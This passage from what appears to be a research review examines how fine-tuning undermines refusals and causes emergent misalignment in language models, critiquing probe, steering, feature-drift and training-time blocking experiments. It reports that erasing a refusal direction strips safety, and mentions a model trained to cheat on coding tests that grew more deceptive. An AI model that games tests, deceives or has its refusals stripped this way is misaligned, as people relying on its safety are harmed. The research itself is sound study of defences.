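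*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that probes for harmful behaviour performed above chance in all 30 pairings of a source model with a different target model. This is evidence that the fine-tuned models share a signal, but they could have inherited it from a common ancestor, so the transfer alone doesn't show that fine-tuning created or amplified it.

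All of these tests need an unrelated concept for comparison, such as whether a prompt is a question or a command. If the probe for that concept fails just as badly, the fine-tuning has reorganised the activations generally, and the harm probe's failure is not evidence of a change specific to safety.

### An angle has no natural zero

Researchers also need a comparison when they measure how far a direction has turned. Tsatsos fitted probes on four pre-trained models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. On the main test set, the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

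Geometry explains why such a large turn can have so little effect on the old probe. If a direction turns by an angle $\theta$ into a dimension along which the prompts barely vary, the gap between the two groups' scores on the old probe shrinks to $\cos\theta$ times its original size. Suppose the gap is three standard deviations and each group's scores are normally distributed. A turn of 30° reduces the gap to 2.6 standard deviations and the AUC from 0.98 to 0.97. Even a turn of 60° would leave an AUC of 0.86.

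Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. In the models trained on reasoning outputs, these rotated about as much as the safety direction. Researchers who reported only the safety direction's 30° rotation might easily have presented it as damage to safety. Du and colleagues observed that the refusal direction rotated steadily, and this result needs the same comparison, ideally along with a training run of similar size that leaves refusals intact.

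Noise in the estimates adds to the apparent rotation. Researchers estimate each direction from a limited number of prompts, and splitting the prompts in half shows how closely two estimates of the same direction agree. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the reliabilities of the estimates in the two models, then roughly:

$$\cos\theta_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos\theta_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_0 r_1}$$

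With reliabilities of 0.8, a direction that hasn't moved at all will appear to have turned by 37°.

The threshold for a small cosine also varies. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3's refusal direction with the corresponding direction in its pre-trained version and got a cosine of 0.155, with reliabilities of 0.99. Since 95% of random directions with a realistic spread gave cosines below 0.070, the pre-trained model did contain a weak precursor. The matching cut-off was 0.41 when Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral judgement at the last token before the answer, where the model's activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions.

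Distances discard even more information, because they don't record the direction of movement. Leong and colleagues found that training on examples of absolute obedience moved harmful and harmless prompts about equally far from their original positions, and inferred that the movement was perpendicular to the harm direction. The distances don't establish this, because both groups could have moved equally far along the harm direction. Projecting the movement onto that direction would show whether they did. The drift score in Pandey and colleagues' mediation analysis has the same limitation.

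Directions can also be separated by a large angle and still function similarly. Kazei obtained refusal directions from a probe, from a learned feature and by direct optimisation. They were 50° to 81° apart, but a strong enough push along any of them had much the same effect. If fine-tuning turned a refusal direction by 50°, the new direction might therefore still be effective at producing refusals.

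### Shared subspaces and drifting features

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether safety occupies a region of its own, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They first calculated how alignment had changed each weight matrix and took the dominant directions of that change as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful answers or mathematics problems and kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace.

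The candidate subspace made harmful training more harmful and mathematical training more useful than random subspaces of the same size did. Removing it from a mixed update (20% harmful examples) reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random directions did, but reduced mathematical ability more. The dominant directions of the harmful update also overlapped more with those of the mathematical update than with the alignment change. Because of the random controls, these results are good evidence against a set of "safety weights" that fine-tuning could avoid.

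Their evidence about activations is less conclusive. They compared the main directions of variation for 5,000 prompts from each of several datasets, and found that harmful prompts sometimes shared more of these directions with mathematics problems than with other harmful prompts. This finding is compatible with the many probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.9. If two groups of prompts vary by 100 units along the same ten directions and differ by one unit along an eleventh, they occupy almost the same subspace, but a probe can still separate them.

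Refusal may well be such a signal, since Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's refusal direction was among the 10% with the least variance. Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison could miss it because it concentrates on the directions with the most variance. Their result shows that no large region is exclusive to safety, but a linear readout might still isolate it.

Researchers can also look for changes in individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained one on the pre-trained version of Gemma-2-2B and also applied it to the chat version. For each version, they selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests relative to harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. The features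 existed before the chat training, but many began to respond to harmful requests only afterwards, a change they call feature drift.

They then combined the chat model's 64 features to approximate its refusal direction and erased this combination from the chat model's activations. The share of harmful requests that got a safe response fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did when they erased the refusal direction itself. Erasing a combination of the pre-trained model's 64 features lowered the share only to about 70%. Adding the chat model's combination to the activations on harmless requests caused refusals about half the time, while adding the pre-trained model's combination caused them in fewer than 5% of cases.

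This is much better evidence than a list of features that changed, although the comparison isn't quite fair. Galichin and colleagues fitted both combinations to the refusal direction, and the chat model's features came closer to it (a cosine of 0.51 against 0.34). Some of the difference in effect may come from that closer match rather than from drift. Comparing combinations with equal cosines would help separate the two. The study also explains how a model gained refusals. To explain their loss, researchers would have to show that these features respond less in the fine-tuned model and that the weaker response makes it comply.

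### What a surviving harm signal rules out

If a probe still separates harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning, and does so better than a text-only classifier, then fine-tuning hasn't erased all information about harm. This makes simple forgetting an unlikely explanation. But the information that refusal depended on may still have been lost, as the example with two coordinates showed.

The signal may not have come from safety training. Lee and colleagues trained probes on three pre-trained models without safety training and obtained AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. A model can therefore carry a strong harm signal without tending to refuse. The signal should survive whether fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pre-trained state or breaks its output stage.

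A high AUC also doesn't mean that later layers receive a normal input. When all the scores shift towards "harmless", a researcher can recover the classification by moving the threshold, but nothing makes that correction inside the network. Layers that respond only to strong harm signals may stop responding, even though the ranking of the prompts is intact. The loss of safety would then begin with the altered signal, despite the high AUC.

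In Lee and colleagues' Llama model, probes kept an AUC of at least 0.89 even though patching had placed much of the damage in the lower half of the network. A surviving signal is therefore little help in locating the damage, so the refusal signal that survives in Guo and colleagues' Llama model is weak evidence that the last layer is at fault.

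## If steering restores refusal, has the cause been found?

Suppose researchers add a direction to a fine-tuned model's activations and the model starts refusing harmful requests again. This is stronger evidence than a probe or an angle, because the researchers changed the computation and the behaviour changed with it. However, it does not show that fine-tuning broke safety by shifting activations in the opposite direction.

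### A lever and a cause

Paracetamol lowers a fever, but nobody gets a fever from a lack of paracetamol. The drug is a lever, which works whatever made the patient ill. A steering direction can be a lever in the same sense. To show that it also carries the loss of safety, researchers need three more premises:

- Fine-tuning moved the model's activations along this direction, away from refusal.
- It moved them about as far as the push that restores refusal.
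- Undoing that movement, and no more, restores about as much safety as fine-tuning removed.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) caused the loss of refusal themselves, by editing the weights of five chat models. The edits cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on an ordinary instruction dataset, which they estimate was about 0.1% refusals, and the rate rose to 61%. Yet across their experiments, fine-tuning undid only about 0.4% of the edits on average. The models had regained refusal by some other route, so restoring it did not show why it had been lost. Likewise, Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples are enough to restore refusals does not by itself show what caused their loss.

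A successful edit is also poor evidence of where in a model a behaviour is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. The best possible edits at those heads worked about as well as training the model to be truthful, but the best edits at 16 randomly chosen heads were often just as effective.

### Comparing the dose with the natural shift

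Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be a direction of length one that points towards refusal. Let $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the average activations on harmful prompts in the aligned and fine-tuned models, at the site where researchers steer. The natural shift is the push that would put back what fine-tuning took away:

$$s = \hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot (\mathbf{h}_0 - \mathbf{h}_1)$$

If $m(c)$ is the fine-tuned model's refusal margin after a push of size $c$, and $m_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's margin, then the natural dose restores this share of the loss:

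$$\frac{m(s) - m(0)}{m_{\text{aligned}} - m(0)}$$

In an invented example, fine-tuning lowers the average coordinate along the direction from 10 to 7, so $s = 3$, and lowers the margin from +4 to −2. A push of 18 brings the margin back to +4, and a team could truthfully report a full recovery, but that push is six times the shift fine-tuning caused. A push of 3 raises the margin only to −1, which restores one of the six lost points, or 17%, so most of the loss must have come about in some other way. If the push of 3 had raised the margin to +3.5, it would have restored 92% of the lost points, and the direction would be a serious candidate for the cause.

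The natural shift can also be zero or negative, which means fine-tuning did not move the model away from refusal along this direction. If steering along it still restores refusal, it must be compensating for damage elsewhere.

The comparison is fair only if both figures refer to the same intervention. Adding 3 units at each of ten layers can shift the residual stream by 30. An average shift also doesn't reflect differences between prompts, so setting each prompt's coordinate to its value in the aligned model is better. This cross-model patching along one direction measures the coordinate's natural indirect effect, though the earlier warning about dormant pathways still applies.

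*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for such a comparison in a different kind of safety failure. Chat models that refuse a harmful request in text sometimes carry it out when they have tools, such as a function that retrieves patient records. The study compares prompts and involves no fine-tuning, but the arithmetic is the same. The natural drop is how far the coordinate along the refusal direction falls, on average, when tools become available. The last three columns show the largest tested steering dose that left fewer than a quarter of the outputs garbled, and its effects.

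| Model | Natural drop | Unsafe calls reversed by undoing the drop | Steering dose | Harmful requests with an unsafe call | Harmless requests with any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 | 24% | 450 | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 20% | 11 | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% |
| Command-R-7B | 26.4 | 34% | 49 | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2,902 | 90% | 12,162 | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% |
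| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.2 | 13% | 20 | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% |

In Mistral, a steering dose about eight times the natural drop removed nearly all unsafe calls, but undoing only the drop reversed just a fifth of them. Qwen needed a dose of 700, more than ten times its natural drop, to bring unsafe calls down to 3%, and at that dose half of its outputs were garbled. Llama is the clearest case of steering working without identifying the cause, because a dose of 20 almost eliminated unsafe calls even though the average drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma comes closest to meeting the third premise, but it had few unsafe calls to begin with, and in nearly all the reversals the model made no call at all.

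### What a steering experiment needs beside it

The usual control is a random direction. When Gupta and colleagues removed one from each model, refusal rates moved by at most two percentage points. This is a weak control because, in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so removing it changes very little. They therefore also removed the direction of the average activation, which has no special connection to refusal. In Llama, this cut refusals of harmful requests from 69% to 34%, whereas removing the refusal direction cut them only to 62%.

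A fair control for steering adds a random direction of the same length at the same layers and positions. If researchers optimised their steering direction, the control needs the same optimisation, as the experiment with random attention heads showed.

Steering can also damage safety when it isn't aimed at refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reported in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) that steering in random directions can make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model to answer in JSON, a data format, also reduced refusals, though by less. Overlap with the refusal direction probably explains part of the damage, but *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable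 and Reducible* (2026) notes that removing the overlap does not fully restore safety. Making an aligned model comply by steering it is therefore weak evidence for a particular mechanism unless steering of the same strength in random directions fails to do so.

Testing only one steering strength can also mislead, because the same direction can increase refusal at one strength and nearly eliminate it at another. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports refusal rates for two Qwen models over a range of strengths. Refusals of unsafe requests peaked at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell almost to zero at higher strengths. Refusals of safe requests also rose, to about 52% in one test.

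Testing on harmless prompts helps distinguish restored safety from indiscriminate refusal. *PatchBench* (2026) deliberately includes a method that pushes every prompt towards refusal. This method can score well on harmful requests, but it makes answers to ordinary ones noticeably worse. Kullback–Leibler divergence provides a finer check by measuring how much an intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues required a value below 0.1 for their refusal directions. Of the five directions that Gupta and colleagues used, only Command-R's met this threshold, at 0.04, while Gemma's was 11.34.

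Coherence matters because a garbled answer contains no usable harmful advice, so it can be mistaken for a safe one. Gupta and colleagues screened for garbled answers and did not interpret any condition in which these made up at least a quarter of the output.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment goes well beyond steering. Wang and colleagues kept ten features and named the one that controlled misalignment best the "toxic persona". It responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

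The feature's increase also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the kinds of advice and code examined. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because the features were ranked partly by how much they increased in the same misaligned models. It is still good support for the first premise, that the feature rises during harmful fine-tuning and in the direction that causes misbehaviour.

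They also suggest why training would amplify the feature. Steering the original model with it made the target answers more probable in every bad-advice dataset and less probable in almost all the good-advice ones. Training aims to make the target answers more probable, so strengthening this persona would be a shortcut. However, they say it is "unclear" how fine-tuning activates the feature.

The other two premises remain untested. For each feature, Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical size of an activation and kept the highest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. This method doesn't take into account how far fine-tuning had raised the feature.

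In several of their models, the feature and the misbehaviour also came apart:

- When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature had already risen substantially, but misalignment was still 0%. It appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.
- Further training on good health advice reduced misalignment in an insecure-code model to 0.5%. The feature became less active but did not return to its original level.
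- In a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, the feature rose while the main misalignment score stayed at 0%, although the model did become more deceptive.

A threshold below which increases have no visible effect could explain all of this. Alternatively, the feature may cause misbehaviour only in combination with other changes. Steering GPT-4o by exactly the increase seen with 5% bad data, and then by the increase seen with 100%, would help to decide between these explanations. If the smaller increase had no effect and the larger one reproduced the fine-tuned model's misalignment, the persona explanation would be much stronger.

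A single feature is unlikely to mediate the whole effect of fine-tuning. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate. No single feature, when steered, produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any fine-tuned model.

### Strong features that fine-tuning barely uses

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this work to four open models. They compared models trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. From the features that differed most, they chose 126 whose descriptions sounded relevant, and 25 of these could induce misalignment.

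The strongest feature was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, against at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. If this feature mediates the effect of fine-tuning, steering must have pushed it further than fine-tuning did. The larger effect is therefore a reason to check the steering strength, rather than especially strong evidence for the explanation.

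The size of the change in a feature's activation after fine-tuning did not correlate with how much misalignment steering with that feature caused. For example, steering with Gemma's "lethal force advocacy" feature could induce 12.5% misalignment, but the feature was less active in the model trained on harmful security advice than in its aligned counterpart. An increase in this feature therefore cannot explain why the model trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 27% of the time.

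Steering could also reduce misalignment, though unevenly. Subtracting the jailbreak persona cut misalignment from 35% to 5% in the medical model but only from 25% to 16% in the legal one. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with another feature reduced it to about 1% in all three fields. Strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty, which harmful fine-tuning had weakened, cut misalignment in the medical version of that model from 27.5% to 1.3%. Because these last two interventions each removed nearly all the misalignment, they cannot account for separate shares of it.

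As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models, each with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists of features that had shifted most. These features induced coherent misalignment at average best rates of only 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. So steering does not produce the effect with just any feature, even among those that fine-tuning amplifies.

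Next, they tested whether raising the features through training would have the same result. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each of 23 features. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after another model cleaned them up and paired them with suitable questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. With milder training, the same model stayed coherent and gave misaligned answers only 0.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues had likewise found that human-written data produced misalignment only alongside incoherence, and that the toxic persona was not very active in those models.

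Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4% misalignment, with few incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% at the same learning rate. The content therefore matters, but so does either its form or some property of machine-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, something ordinary web text would do poorly.

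This gap between steering and training counts against the simple claim that raising a persona feature is enough to cause misalignment. The feature could still be a mediator, because the documents may have raised it too little to cause misalignment. Only eight of the 23 features rose enough to rank among the 200 largest increases. Steering the original models by the increases that the documents produced would show whether those increases were too small.

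### Several directions, one behaviour

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), the source of the cones mentioned earlier, reports that every model tested has a set of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal, as does any mixture of them with no negative amounts. More than one direction can therefore probably restore refusal, so finding one that does narrows the search less than it would if it were the only one.

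Fine-tuning could move a model along only one of these five directions, yet steering along any of them might restore refusals. Five teams could each find a different direction, report a successful repair and name a different cause. Their steering results would all be correct, but nobody could tell from them which direction fine-tuning had moved the model along. Perpendicular directions may also feed into the same later layers, so the five directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms.

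Safety training seems to affect more than one direction. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and examined the changes in its activations. One dominant direction predicted refusal, while smaller ones responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories and helped strengthen or weaken the dominant one. Fine-tuning could therefore weaken refusal by disturbing a smaller direction, and steering along the dominant one might restore refusal without repairing that damage. A single direction explains even less in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in one such model depends on the written reasoning as well as the activations.

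### When removing a component brings refusals back

Restoring refusal by removing part of a model can look more convincing than steering the model toward it, because the removed part seems to have caused the failure. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models with weak safety. On harmful requests, a refusal probe's scores stayed high through most of the written reasoning but fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The team traced the drop to a small group of attention heads. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

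Yin and colleagues acknowledge that switching off heads can disturb other abilities and that models can partly compensate for the loss. They also compared poorly aligned reasoning models with better aligned ones, which does not show what the heads did before the reasoning training. This makes it harder to tell why training weakened safety.

Switching off part of a model can restore refusal even if fine-tuning never changed that part. Suppose an aligned model's refusal margin on a harmful request is +4, because one part of the network adds 6 points and a group of heads subtracts 2. If fine-tuning weakens the first part from 6 to 1, the margin falls to −1 and the model complies. Switching off the unchanged heads raises the margin to +1, so the model refuses again. If fine-tuning had instead made the heads subtract 7 points, the margin would also have fallen to −1, but the heads would have caused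 the drop. Switching them off restores refusal in both cases, so researchers also have to measure the heads' contribution before fine-tuning.

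## What happens when the suspected change is blocked during fine-tuning?

Steering and patching act on a finished model. Researchers can also repeat the fine-tuning, block the suspected change while the model learns, and check whether the model stays safe. This test comes closer than any other to what training does, because it intervenes in the process that causes the damage and produces a complete training run. It also avoids the drift condition, since researchers set the mediator themselves and don't have to assume that it varied as if at random. But a model that cannot change in one way may learn less, or may learn the same thing in another way, and either would make the results hard to interpret.

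### What a blocked run measures

Let $a=1$ stand for fine-tuning and $a=0$ for no fine-tuning, and let $m$ be the value at which the block holds the mediator. The blocked run gives $Y(1,m)$, the ASR after fine-tuning with the mediator held at $m$. The controlled direct effect is $Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)$, where $Y(0,m)$ is the original model's ASR with the mediator held at the same value.

Suppose the aligned model has an ASR of 5%, ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 65%, and fine-tuning with the block raises it only to 25%. The block prevented 40 points of the 60-point increase. If it kept the mediator where it was in the aligned model, the remaining 20 points are the controlled direct effect, which is the damage fine-tuning does without this internal change.

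Those 40 points are the indirect effect only if the block keeps the mediator at the aligned model's own value on every prompt and has no other influence on training. In that case, $m = M(0)$, the controlled direct effect equals the pure direct effect, and the remainder is the NIE. Real blocks are cruder, in that some set a coordinate to zero, some only slow its movement, and one pushed it past its starting point.

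The difference matters because a block can prevent damage that never went through the mediator. For example, fine-tuning might leave a refusal coordinate at 10 and do all its harm through other changes, so that the indirect effect is zero. A block that forces the coordinate up to 14 could still lower the ASR from 65% to 25%. Epidemiologists call the total effect minus the controlled direct effect the *portion eliminated*. It measures how much damage a defender would remove by holding the mediator at $m$, not how the damage arises in ordinary fine-tuning.

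In studies that compare harmful data with control data, fine-tuning on the control data also changes the mediator, by an amount that varies from run to run, so no single $m$ equals $M(0)$ in every run. Researchers also have to block the change in both harmful and control runs, because blocking it only in the harmful runs leaves $Y(0,m)$ unknown.

### Blocking the way back

In the reversion account, fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its earlier state. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* tests this with a direction defined by the model's training history. The cosine between the model's movement in activation space and this direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by the twentieth. When the team blocked movement along the direction, 8.5% of responses were harmful at step 100, compared with 19.0% without the block, and task performance fell little.

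The share of the damage that the block prevented depends on the model's harmfulness rate before fine-tuning. That share is 55% if the rate was 0%, 75% if it was 5%, and 100% if it was 8.5%.

The block also reversed the movement, with a final cosine of −0.21, so the model moved away from its earlier state. If harmfulness changed in proportion to the cosine, stopping at zero would have left harmfulness at about 11%, and the other 2.6 points of improvement would have come from the reversal. A run that held the cosine at zero would test the account better.

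The cosines are weaker evidence than they look. All 24 exceeded the 99th percentile for directions drawn uniformly at random from the whole activation space, but in 4,096 dimensions that percentile is only about 0.04. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so two unrelated changes to a model can easily have a much higher cosine than that.

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved the chat model Qwen2.5-32B back toward its pre-trained version. The cosine was 0.75 to 0.80 for both insecure and secure code, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, but only LoRA on insecure code produced appreciable emergent misalignment. A model can therefore move strongly toward its earlier state without becoming broadly misaligned. Lost refusals may be different, and the blocking result is still a good reason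 to take reversion seriously as a possible explanation for them. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison run that blocked another direction along which fine-tuning moves the model just as strongly.

### Penalising movement along the refusal direction

Du and colleagues tested their drift account with a method called ProCon, which adds a penalty to the training objective. For each layer $l$ and each token $j$ of the target answer, let $z_j^{(l)}$ be the activation's coordinate along the original refusal direction, and $z_{j,0}^{(l)}$ its value before fine-tuning. Training then minimises:

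$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \left| z_j^{(l)} - z_{j,0}^{(l)} \right|$$

They trained three chat models with LoRA on a mixture of 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreaks. An answer counted as unsafe unless it contained one of a list of refusal phrases. SWAT, an earlier defence that does not use the refusal direction, shifts more of the learning to parts of the model where changes do little harm to safety.

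| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early only | SWAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 55.9% |

The light penalty prevented 59% of the damage in Llama 2 and 65% in Qwen2, but only 13% in Llama 3. Scores on the reasoning task stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case, so the models still learned the task. A strong penalty throughout training lowered the ASR further but reduced the task gains. Du and colleagues therefore applied it only in the early epochs, when the refusal direction turns fastest, and then continued training without it. Ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of epochs made safety worse, so the extra epochs don't explain the benefit.

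These results fit the drift account, but the penalty targets a different variable. It restrains the coordinates of harmless training answers along the old direction, whereas drift is the angle between the old direction and a recomputed one. The penalty did reduce this angle in all three models, but it also acted on every layer and every answer token, so it must have restrained much else. When the team penalised only the last layer, the ASR was 48.3% in Llama 2, 69.7% in Llama 3 and 46.1% in Qwen2.

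Du and colleagues compared ProCon with other defences but not with the same penalty on other directions. The obvious control is to penalise a random direction, preferably one along which ordinary fine-tuning moves the activations about as far as it does along the refusal direction. Without this control, we can't tell whether the choice of the refusal direction matters or whether holding the activations near their old values would help along almost any direction in which fine-tuning moves them a lot.

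*RefusalGuard* protects a whole refusal subspace. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations, penalizing the part of each edit that lies inside the subspace. After LoRA fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 69–75% on three benchmarks, compared with 0.9–2.0% with RefusalGuard.

That comparison changes both the training method and the penalty. A fairer baseline is the same kind of edit without the penalty, and the paper's plots show that this also damages refusals quickly, which supports the role of the penalty. The training data is a bigger problem. All ten examples teach the model to comply with harmful requests, so a block that preserves refusal also prevents the model from learning what the examples teach. Other abilities also suffered somewhat, with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,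 at 67% compared with 76% after LoRA. The safety figures are puzzling too, because on one benchmark the protected model refused 99% of requests, yet apparently 21% of its answers received the highest harmfulness grade.

### Did the model still learn its lesson?

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. The main directions of this difference formed a small subspace, which was similar across four unrelated subjects.

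Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the subspace out of the residual stream at every step. The table compares this with three other interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Project out of activations during training | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Project out of the finished model as it answers | Removes 36% of the misalignment | A random subspace removes none |
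| Add to the original model at the highest usable dose | 0% → 45.4% | No misalignment from a random vector |
| Project out of the weight gradient during training | 26.7% → 26.6% | – |

The first two rows differ on how much the misalignment depends on the same subspace. A study of the finished model would attribute about a third of the misalignment to it, while the training-time result suggests that no misalignment forms without it. Both can be true because they concern different mediators, the subspace's activity while the model learns and its activity while the finished model answers. Training may reach a misaligned state through the subspace, and other parts of the network may then help express it. Projecting a finished model's activations may also be a weaker intervention than blocking the subspace during training.

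But the blocked model also lost the narrow behaviour. The share of cases in which it gave the bad advice it was trained on fell from 90.2% to zero, far more than the five-point drop Nadaf had set in advance as the limit. A model that never learns to give bad advice is unlikely to become misaligned on other subjects.

Nadaf points out that the loss is partly built into the measurement. The same alignment score determines whether an answer counts as misaligned or as bad advice, so anything that raises alignment everywhere must reduce both. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, so the block did not make the model incoherent. But the block may have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless speaker at all, which would not be surprising given how Nadaf found the subspace.

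A second intervention gives some support to this reading. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along a set of directions shared by several misaligned models. A margin that measures the model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when random directions were blocked. The intervention also reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. The margin for that task fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while blocking random directions left it at 9.56.

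The random control in the main experiment has the same weakness as removing a random direction from a finished model. It removes very little of the activation, whereas removing the persona subspace may remove far more. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control matched for how much the model uses the subspace. The persona subspace also overlaps with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, so projecting out the subspace might have damaged that character instead. But misalignment was still 0% when the overlap was removed first, which answers this concern.

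*BLOCK-EM* does better at keeping the narrow lesson. The team compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice and looked for features in layer 20 that could both induce misalignment in the first model and reduce it in the second. They kept 20. During a new fine-tuning run, they penalised each of these features whenever it moved past its value in the aligned model in the harmful direction. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is:

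$$\lambda \sum_k \max\!\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{aligned}}\right)^2$$

The penalty comes closer than a projection to holding the mediator at $M(0)$, because it is one-sided and starts from the aligned model's value on the same text. A moderate penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 21%, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as often as before. A penalty a hundred times stronger cut misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. When the team also froze the layers above the block, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence. Blocking the same 20 features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% in six other subjects.

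Penalising random features had little or no effect, and penalising the features that had merely shifted most achieved at best a partial reduction. The result was also weaker when the penalty opposed the wrong direction of change for some features. These controls suit the argument much better than a random subspace of equal rank does.

A block that removes the misalignment and preserves the narrow skill may still have worked only by slowing learning. Stopping training early had the same result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. In *BLOCK-EM*, the final training loss rose modestly as the penalty grew stronger. The control is an unblocked run stopped at the same training loss as the blocked run. If the unblocked run is still misaligned, slower learning cannot explain the block's effect.

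### Why steering away from misalignment made it worse

Drake and Eberstadt also studied a persona direction, computed from the difference in average activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They first showed that the direction influences finished models. Adding a direction taken from one version of Qwen2.5-32B to another version that shared only its pre-training produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

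Pushing a 7B model away from this direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%, although one would expect the push to protect the model. These rates are averages over three training seeds, and the increase was at least 23 points for every seed. Pushes of the same size in random directions gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, below the 24.2% without steering.

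This happens because training compensates for the intervention. Suppose a model's coordinate along the persona direction is 2, and the model produces the bad advice most easily at 5. The table shows what happens if training fully adapts to each intervention and researchers then remove it before testing.

| Intervention during training | Change that the weights learn | Coordinate at test |
|---|---|---|
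| None | +3 | 5 |
| Penalty on movement | +1, for example | 3 |
| Steer by −4 | +7 | 9 |
| Steer by +3 | 0 | 2 |
| Project the direction out | No pull either way | About 2 |

When researchers steer by −4 during fine-tuning, the weights have to learn a shift of 7, which is the original 3 plus another 4 to cancel the steering. The full shift remains when the steering is removed at test time. With projection, later layers receive zero along the direction whatever the weights do, so learning a shift along it can't improve the model's answers during training.

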